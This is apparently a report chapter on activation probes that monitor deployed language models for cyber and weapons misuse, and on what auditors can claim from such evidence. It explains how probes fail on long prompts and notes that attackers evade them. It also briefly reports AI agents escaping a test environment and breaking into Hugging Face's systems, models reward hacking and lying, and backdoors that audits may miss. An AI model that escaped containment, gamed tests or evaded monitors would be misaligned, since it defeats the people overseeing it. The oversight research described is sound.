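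Evidence from a model's internals may become more important as its written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain whole networks towards investigating incidents and monitoring models' activations directly.

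## Monitoring activations in deployed systems

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both monitor the activations of models that the public uses, partly to catch people who want help with cyberattacks. The detectors they describe are trained probes, not single neurons. Probes make sense for a company with plenty of labelled examples, since Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers. Probes also need almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the activations.

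These probes are used to detect attempts at misuse in requests and conversations, whereas the malicious-code neuron would be used to detect malicious code. For example, an analyst who pastes in a credential stealer and asks how to remove it has a good reason to show the model malicious code, while an attacker may ask for help in plain English without including any code.

### From token scores to an alarm

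A linear probe has a weight vector w, as long as the model's activation vector. At each token it takes the dot product of w with the activation x. The simplest way to score a whole prompt of n tokens is to average these products and add a learned offset b:

score = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) / n + b

The monitor raises an alarm if the score is above a chosen threshold.

Averaging works badly on long prompts. Suppose b and the threshold are both zero, and the probe scores each token of a harmful request 6 and each token of ordinary code −2. A prompt with 400 harmful tokens and 600 ordinary ones averages 1.2, which raises an alarm. If the same 400 tokens arrive with a 900,000-token codebase, the average is about −2, which doesn't.

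Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution but, as with neurons, makes false alarms more likely in longer text. If one ordinary token in a million scores above the threshold, the monitor will wrongly flag 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts.

A compromise is to average the scores over a short sliding window, say ten tokens, and keep the highest average. If one stray token scores 6 and the other nine in the window score −2, the average is −1.2, which raises no alarm. Ten harmful tokens in a row, each scoring 6, would average 6 and raise one.

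### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of combining token scores. The probes had to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attack prompts and harmless questions that resemble them, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

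The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts and then tested them on long ones too. The long harmless prompts, which they made by adding public code to real coding requests, averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Training on long prompts took 22 times the resources.

The probes in the comparison worked as follows:

- The mean probe averages over all tokens, as in the formula above.
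- The moving-average probe updates a running average at each token, giving half the weight to the newest score, and keeps the highest value.
- The attention probe learns which tokens should count most in the average.
- The MultiMax probe scores tokens in several learned ways, takes the highest token score for each and adds these up.
- The rolling attention probe takes an attention-weighted average in each ten-token window and keeps the highest.

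The last three also pass the activations through a small neural network first, so they aren't strictly linear. For comparison, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to classify the prompts.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Harmless security questions flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 11.4% | 6.2% |
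| Moving-average probe | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 16.8% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 7.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 14.1% | 2.0% |

The mean probe missed nearly every long attack. MultiMax caught almost all of them but flagged many harmless long prompts, and a larger version flagged 82% of the harmless ones. The rolling attention probe did reasonably well on both long attacks and harmless long prompts, without being trained on any long prompts.

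The paper says at one point that a version of the rolling probe outperformed all the language models, but in its main results Flash did slightly better. The paper also uses the word "comparable", which seems fairer, especially as the margins of error are wide. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

The overall error depends on how much weight the company gives each kind of mistake. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2. They considered it acceptable to flag some of those questions, and the rolling probe flagged about one in 15. A security firm choosing a model for its own staff would probably want different weights, and might then prefer a different probe.

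Attackers can evade all the detectors, and the researchers say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them. Google has nevertheless used the findings to put misuse probes into public versions of Gemini.

### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

A company can run a probe on everything and pass only suspicious cases to a classifier, which takes more compute.

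Suppose a service receives a million requests, and checking each one for harm with a language model costs one cent. Checking them all costs $10,000. A probe at a ten-thousandth of the price checks them all for $1. If the probe sends 5% of requests to the language model, checking those 50,000 costs another $500, for a total of $501.

The second check also removes most of the false alarms. Suppose the 50,000 requests include 95 of the harmful ones. If the language model flags 90 of the 95, along with 0.5% of the harmless requests, it flags about 340 requests in all, and 26% of them are harmful. But however good the language model is, it can't flag the five harmful requests that the probe didn't pass on.

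Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. The probe's classification is used when its score is very low or very high, and a language model classifies the cases in between. Passing about 8% of cases to the language model Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. One such combination did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. Past a certain point, sending more cases to the language model made the results worse, so the probe must have been right about some prompts that the language model misclassified.

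### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic developed a similar system to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues had used separate language models to check prompts and answers. These checks increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

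Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put a linear probe in front. It reads the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at each token, including while the model writes its answer. If the score rises above a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

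Keeping the probe's score helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In tests, combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

Training a probe to interrupt an answer is harder than training one to classify a finished conversation. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one later discusses a weapon. The labels apply to whole conversations, so ordinary training would push the probe to give the shared opening a 50% probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. The probe can then score the opening as harmless without a large penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't stop an answer.

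For a model with 46 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, the probe needs an estimated 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of it.

| System | Relative cost | Traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attempts |
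|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 1.87 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.89 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.88 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.51 |

The new system uses far less compute, although part of the saving came from running the classifier itself more efficiently. Its refusal rate was 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for the older design in the paper's own test. This is a smaller improvement than the paper's comparison with the 0.38% from 2025 suggests, and two of the systems without a probe refused less than the new one.

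The last column is also only weak evidence that the probe made the system more secure. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with an expected 1.7 at the two-classifier system's rate, and a difference that small could easily be chance. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the probe alone nearly matched the Haiku classifier, with roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeding, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

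We can't tell from these results how well the same design would work on cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues consider cyber misuse a particularly difficult case because harmful requests closely resemble valuable defensive work and even ordinary coding.

### Anthropic's cyber probes

Anthropic introduced six probes for cyber misuse with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Cyber Security News, they measure the model's activations while it generates a response. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic was also expanding its ability to block traffic it identified as malicious. Anthropic had good reason to expect legitimate users to trigger such probes. It had itself used Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 genuine vulnerabilities, which it was reporting so that others could fix them.

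A few months later, Anthropic sorted cyber activity into three categories for Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 3*, a summary of that model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks), lists them:

- Prohibited use has virtually no harmless purpose. An example is developing a computer worm.
- High-risk dual use has some harmless purposes but could do significant damage. An example is developing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw.
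- Dual use is the remaining category.

Anthropic gave only vetted partners access to Mythos Preview, so the probes weren't the only protection. Anthropic then had to decide how to treat the same categories in models for the general public.

Anthropic explains in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that when Fable 5's classifiers detect cyber use, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. These classifiers may not all be probes. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher on skills like exploit development. A legitimate security researcher who uses Fable 5 still gets an answer, but without that extra ability.

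When Anthropic announced Fable 5, it acknowledged that the safeguards would frustrate some users and said it aimed to reduce false positives. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi complains of being unable to ask Fable about its own system card, but reports not triggering the classifiers otherwise. That is one writer's experience, and people who work in security every day probably trigger them more often.

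According to the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic has since loosened its rules to permit some searching for vulnerabilities, as it does with Claude Opus 5, but still intends to block the same risky dual-use exchanges. Even with a perfect detector of vulnerability research, Anthropic would still have to decide whether to allow it.

### Rules that others can reuse

Each company trains its probes on its own labels, which outsiders can't easily inspect or adapt. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more open system, modelled on the detection rules that cybersecurity teams share through tools like Snort and YARA.

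GAVEL detects small "cognitive elements" in a model's activations and combines them into rules with AND, OR and NOT. Its rule for phishing requires the model to be creating content AND either telling someone to click or provide something OR dealing with personal information. The rule for SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, requires the model to be writing a query AND dealing with incorrect SQL syntax.

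To train the detector, the researchers collected about 300 short texts for each of 23 elements. They asked the model to revise each text while thinking about the element, and recorded its activations. The detector caught 95.5% of cases on average using the outputs of the attention layers, compared with 82.3% using those of the MLPs, so a search limited to MLP neurons would have missed the better signal.

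On Mistral-7B, GAVEL was more precise than a classifier trained directly on each kind of misuse. That classifier wrongly flagged 35% of harmless conversations related to phishing, while GAVEL flagged almost none. GAVEL added less than 1% to the time per token. When a rule fires, the user can see which elements triggered it and on which words.

The results probably overstate GAVEL's performance, though. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the misuse test conversations, so the two may share a style. GAVEL's false-positive rate was 0.8% on one collection of ordinary conversations but 8.8% on another, which is far too high for a public service.

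Rozenfeld and colleagues have released the code, the data and a tool for writing rules, but they describe GAVEL as a first step and have tested it only on fairly small models. The rules and training texts can move from one model to another, but each model's owner has to record new activations and retrain the detector.

A rule for credential theft might require code that reads credentials AND uploads them AND runs without the user's knowledge. The backup script would also match the first two elements, so the rule would depend on how well GAVEL could detect the third. The explanation also covers only which elements were detected, not why, because each element's detector is itself a trained classifier that may have learned the wrong thing.

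### Monitoring without knowing the mechanism

A probe can detect harmful requests even if nobody knows how the model recognises them. It needs only a consistent difference between the activations on harmful and harmless requests, regardless of which neurons or attention heads produce the difference or whether the model uses it. Researchers can measure the probe's error rates on labelled examples, and those rates matter more for a monitor than a circuit diagram does.

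The main drawback is that failures are hard to explain. If a probe flags a harmless question about the Equifax breach, an engineer can see which tokens scored highest, but not whether the probe responded to the company's name, the word "exploited" or the question's phrasing. The engineer can add similar questions to the training data and try again, but without knowing what the new probe will get wrong. Good scores on familiar data can be misleading, as with Wang and colleagues' probes, which had learned the wording of their training prompts.

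The company also has to train a new probe for each model, because a probe's weight vector is meaningful only in the activation space it was trained on. A neuron identified in one model doesn't carry over to another either, but a new probe needs labelled examples every time.

Researchers can learn something about what a probe detects without tracing a circuit. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, which is when a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers used simple code examples to find a direction for reward hacking, then looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One described computers designed to be fast only during speed tests, and another described an image system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Neither resembles the original code, which suggests that the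 direction represents something like gaming a test. Top examples can mislead here, as they can with neurons, but Goodfire also reports that its probes caught cases that a language model missed when reading the written reasoning.

Monitoring activations is appealing in large part because it is cheap. Goodfire notes that Anthropic's investigation of its 2026 security incidents covered 481 million transcripts, and running a second language model at that scale would be slow and expensive.

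### Should researchers still seek full explanations?

When Anthropic's interpretability team shifted towards monitoring, it also chose to favour work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to the priorities that Lindsey set out on December 3, 2026. The team wants to catch misbehaviour as it happens in training and deployment, even when a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal it, and to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour. It still does basic research, including on how models generalise, but at several levels of detail.

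Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they can measure whether their methods help.

There is still a good case for seeking fuller explanations of how models work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called working out what models are thinking and how they operate a task of "overriding importance". A probe trained on labelled cyberattacks can't be expected to find a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has labelled. It also can't be used to predict a mistake from the model's mechanism, as Gao and colleagues did with their bracket-counting circuit. But their model was very small, and tracing a circuit in a large one often fails. A company that has to decide within seconds whether to block a request can't wait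 for these methods to improve.

Research on neurons could still help to explain a probe's mistakes. A linear probe on the residual stream takes a dot product with a sum of contributions, so its score at a token is also a sum. Leaving aside any rescaling, a neuron with activation a contributes

a × (w · w_down)

where w is the probe's weight vector and w_down is the neuron's output vector. Suppose the probe flags the Equifax question, and a neuron for data breaches has an activation of 5 and a dot product of 0.4 with the probe's weights. The neuron then adds 2 to the score at that token. If most of the score comes from such neurons, the probe is probably responding to the topic and not to any intention to attack. The calculation won't explain why the neurons fired, and attention heads contribute to the score too, but it could tell the engineer which harmless examples to add.

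## What an auditor can state from such evidence

Neuron searches, probes and circuit traces produce scores and graphs, which an auditor has to turn into statements that other people will rely on. Someone deciding whether to install a model may read only "the monitor detects malicious code" and not the test that supports it.

### Found, caught and absent

"We found X" is the easiest statement to support. A few dozen runs with and without a suspected trigger can be enough to report a behaviour. The auditor doesn't need to know which neurons are involved or how often the method misses such behaviours.

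To claim that "the monitor catches 92% of X on this test set", an auditor needs labelled samples that were not used to build the monitor, a threshold fixed beforehand and a false-positive rate. The description of the test set matters as much as the percentage. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes to detect lies in four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With the most data and full access to the models' internals, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, where a system prompt had told the model to deceive. On other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a question from a user with harmful intent, the average was 0.67. The researchers suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to lie. An auditor who reported only that a probe "detects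 lies with an AUROC of 0.99" would therefore mislead most readers, even though the figure is correct.

The claim "X is absent" is much harder to support, because the auditor has to show that the search would have found X if it were there. Usually an auditor can give only an upper limit on how often X happens.

### How much a clean result shows

Suppose a monitor catches all 300 malicious packages in a test. If its true miss rate is p, and the packages are independent of one another, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. The largest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

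(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The auditor can therefore state that the miss rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. A single miss would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

If the 300 packages are 30 attacks in ten nearly identical versions each, the limit is closer to 9.5%. Similarly, running one prompt 300 times tests only that prompt.

The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test. A test on 300 Python packages provides very little evidence about JavaScript. The problem is worse when the auditor is looking for a hidden behaviour, because a backdoor might work every time its trigger phrase appears and never show up in 300 prompts without it. Even without a trigger, a behaviour that occurs in just under 1% of requests would cause nearly 10,000 incidents a day in a service that handles a million requests daily.

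Searching a model's internals might reveal a backdoor to an auditor who doesn't have the trigger, but finding nothing is informative only if such searches usually succeed when a backdoor is present. Szablewski and colleagues measured success rates for activation oracles of 41.1% on directly trained models and 16.3% on distilled ones. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the search never raises a false alarm, finding nothing would lower that chance only to about 6% at the first rate and 8.5% at the second. The auditor should report the search, its success rate on planted behaviours and the negative result, but should not say that the behaviour is absent.

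### What each method needs

Much of this depends on what the company lets the auditor see.

| Access | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Ask for verdicts, test suspected triggers, measure how often a behaviour occurs |
| Activations, read only | Test neurons and probes as detectors |
| Gradients, and activations the auditor can change | Ablate, patch and steer; rank neurons by attribution |
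| Weights | Read every neuron's input and output vectors; trace circuits |
| Weights of the base model | Compare neurons before and after finetuning; restore the originals |
| Training data | Look for the source of a behaviour; check that test samples are new to the model |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes the access in the first row as black-box, observing some activations as grey-box, and changing them as white-box. Under this scheme, a grey-box auditor could show that a neuron detects malicious code but couldn't test whether the model uses that neuron.

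Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make the best-known case against relying on outputs alone. They argue that auditors with white-box access can attack a model more strongly, interpret it more thoroughly and finetune it. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to code, data and documentation, to examine how the company developed the model. Charnock and colleagues add that there are far too many possible inputs for sampling to cover efficiently, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors.

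By contrast, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum. It credits this access with letting the auditor test the system's actual behaviour, using a method that works whatever is inside the model. The paper also warns that overly broad access could damage a company's competitive position or help attackers.

Goyal and colleagues compared lie detectors built with different amounts of data and access to a model. With 3,000 transcripts but no activations, the detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and the activations from one layer near the output, they averaged 0.92, and with both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. A company reluctant to expose the whole model could therefore offer one layer with little loss in detection performance, at least for this task. But on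 one unfamiliar kind of lie, probes using activations did somewhat worse than probes using only the text and a summary of the model's word probabilities. For estimating whether a classifier treats two groups equally, the amount of data and computing power mattered more than access.

I find the case for white-box access convincing for any claim about a neuron's role, because an auditor cannot ablate a neuron through a chat interface. The case is weaker for claims about behaviour, where testing a large and varied set of prompts may be more useful than examining the model's internals.

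### Who has had access

Company staff are the only people who routinely have everything in the table, and even they may face limits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that internal auditors should have unrestricted access to whatever their work requires, but that wider access to model weights brings risks. The paper also borrows the auditing profession's distinction between "reasonable assurance", which requires a minimum level of access, and "limited assurance", which is all an auditor can offer below that level.

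Outsiders have had much less access. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that the US and British government AI institutes and outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research had tested its models. Assessors of its o3 model received early versions and the final candidates, but Britain's institute and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) concluded that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, received model internals or training data.

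That began to change in November 2026, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Goodfire will analyse model internals, but mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR can sample saved versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and read its monitoring records.

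The nonprofit lab Transluce has six weeks of access to a few models, including their raw written reasoning. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI decides whether to grant further access and may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Critics told NPR that the pilot falls far short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Researchers at the safety group Nightingale warned that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). If that happens, Apollo should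 write "we could not determine whether X" in its report, and readers shouldn't mistake this for a clean result.

Companies have reasons to be cautious about giving auditors access. Charnock and colleagues say that someone with a model's output probabilities may be able to work out details of its architecture, and that access to activations and gradients makes reverse engineering easier. Evaluators who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another, and supervising them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by letting auditors run their methods on the company's own servers, so that the weights never leave. This seems right for most of the tests a neuron claim needs, because the auditor has to run experiments on the weights but doesn't need a copy of them.

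### What current rules ask for

The most relevant official text is probably the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Signatories must give their evaluation teams adequate access, including, "as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" and the model's written reasoning. The teams should also have enough time, and under the Code at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators are entitled to adequate access on the same basis, but a company can do without them if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none.

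The appendix on evaluations requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For a neuron, an auditor could reasonably take these to mean matched controls, tests on new kinds of code, and a recorded model version and threshold. The appendix doesn't explain when access to activations is "appropriate". It also doesn't mention neurons, probes or circuits, or set an error rate that such evidence has to meet.

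Charnock and colleagues propose that black-box access corresponds to the Code's "best practice", grey-box access to "the state of the art" and white-box access to "more innovative" processes. If regulators agreed, ablating a neuron would go beyond what they normally expect. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information and access to models were due to take effect on August 2, 2026.

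California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", a term that Goyal and colleagues describe as narrowly defined. The law didn't require a report when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three outside researchers then investigated for six days, but they could address only seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. A duty to report incidents doesn't give an auditor access to a model's activations. Goyal and colleagues also mention proposed federal audit requirements, but these are not yet law.

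Voluntary standards come closer to requiring the access an auditor needs to test a claim about a neuron. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". If the characteristic is a neuron's role in a verdict, that access ought to include the ability to change the neuron's activation. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories also ask evaluators to disclose the nature of their access. Every audit entry should include this information.

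### When a finding lapses

A finding about a neuron no longer applies if the company trains a new model from scratch. After further finetuning, the neuron may well do much the same thing, since Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning reuses existing functions. But its activations may have shifted relative to the threshold, so the auditor has to repeat the detection test and the intervention. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly even during the 20 business days before release.

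A new system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but it can change the activations, because every later token can attend to the prompt. If the prompt tells the model that it is a malware analyst, a neuron that detects malicious code might be partly active on every script. Tools can matter just as much, since an auditor who pasted whole scripts into the model has learned little about an agent that reads files in fragments. If the agent runs a file without reading it, no neuron can respond to the file's code. Detection figures also go out of date even if the model stays the same, because attackers write new malware.

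Under the EU code, companies don't have to repeat assessments that are "still appropriate". They can treat a new model as similarly safe if they foresee no materially different risks, the model scores no higher on light benchmarks, and they know of no differences that would materially raise the risk. A lightly finetuned model could meet these conditions even if a neuron's false-positive rate had doubled, so an auditor shouldn't rely on them to apply the earlier model's detection figures to the new one.

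Findings about one version of a model don't extend to earlier versions either. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that tests on a final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

### A worked entry

Suppose a company believes that one neuron in its code-review model detects malicious code and asks an auditor to check. The details below are invented.

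| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | MLP neuron 7,104 in layer 19, negative activations; lowest value in the file; threshold −4.2, fixed before the final test |
| Model | Checkpoint 3, finetuned from an open 8-billion-parameter model; standard system prompt; no tools |
| Access | Weights, activations and base model; no training data |
| Selection | Best of 40 shortlisted neurons, from 458,752 searched, using separate samples |
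| Credential stealers, recent and undisguised | Flags 276 of 300 (92%; 95% interval 88–95%) |
| Disguised credential stealers | Flags 18 of 60 (30%; 20–43%) |
| Ordinary harmless packages | Flags 30 of 3,000 (1%; 0.7–1.4%) |
| Backup scripts with similar calls | Flags 178 of 200 (89%; 84–93%) |
| Edited backup scripts | Flags 14 of 200 without the upload, 20 of 200 without the file reading, 176 of 200 with variables renamed |
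| Probe, for comparison | Flags 291 of the 300 undisguised stealers and 44 of the 200 backup scripts |
| Intervention | Holding the neuron at its average for harmless code changes 12 of 240 correct "malicious" verdicts |
| Controls | Equivalent changes to 20 random neurons in the layer alter 0 to 4 verdicts each; arithmetic scores stay the same |
| Lapses | On any change to the weights, system prompt or tools; otherwise after six months |

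The backup scripts show that the neuron isn't a malware detector, and the edits show what it responds to instead. The intervention had a larger effect than any of the controls, but it left 95% of the verdicts unchanged. Other neurons may also carry this kind of information, so the auditor can't say that the model hardly uses it. The auditor also can't say that the model has no malicious-code neuron, because they ran the full set of tests on only one neuron.

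With this evidence, an auditor can state, "In checkpoint 3, under the conditions listed, neuron 7,104 in layer 19 responds to Python code that reads files and uploads them. It flagged 92% of undisguised credential stealers in our test set and 89% of comparable backup scripts, so we do not recommend using it to tell theft from backup. Changing this neuron alone altered 5% of the model's correct 'malicious' verdicts."
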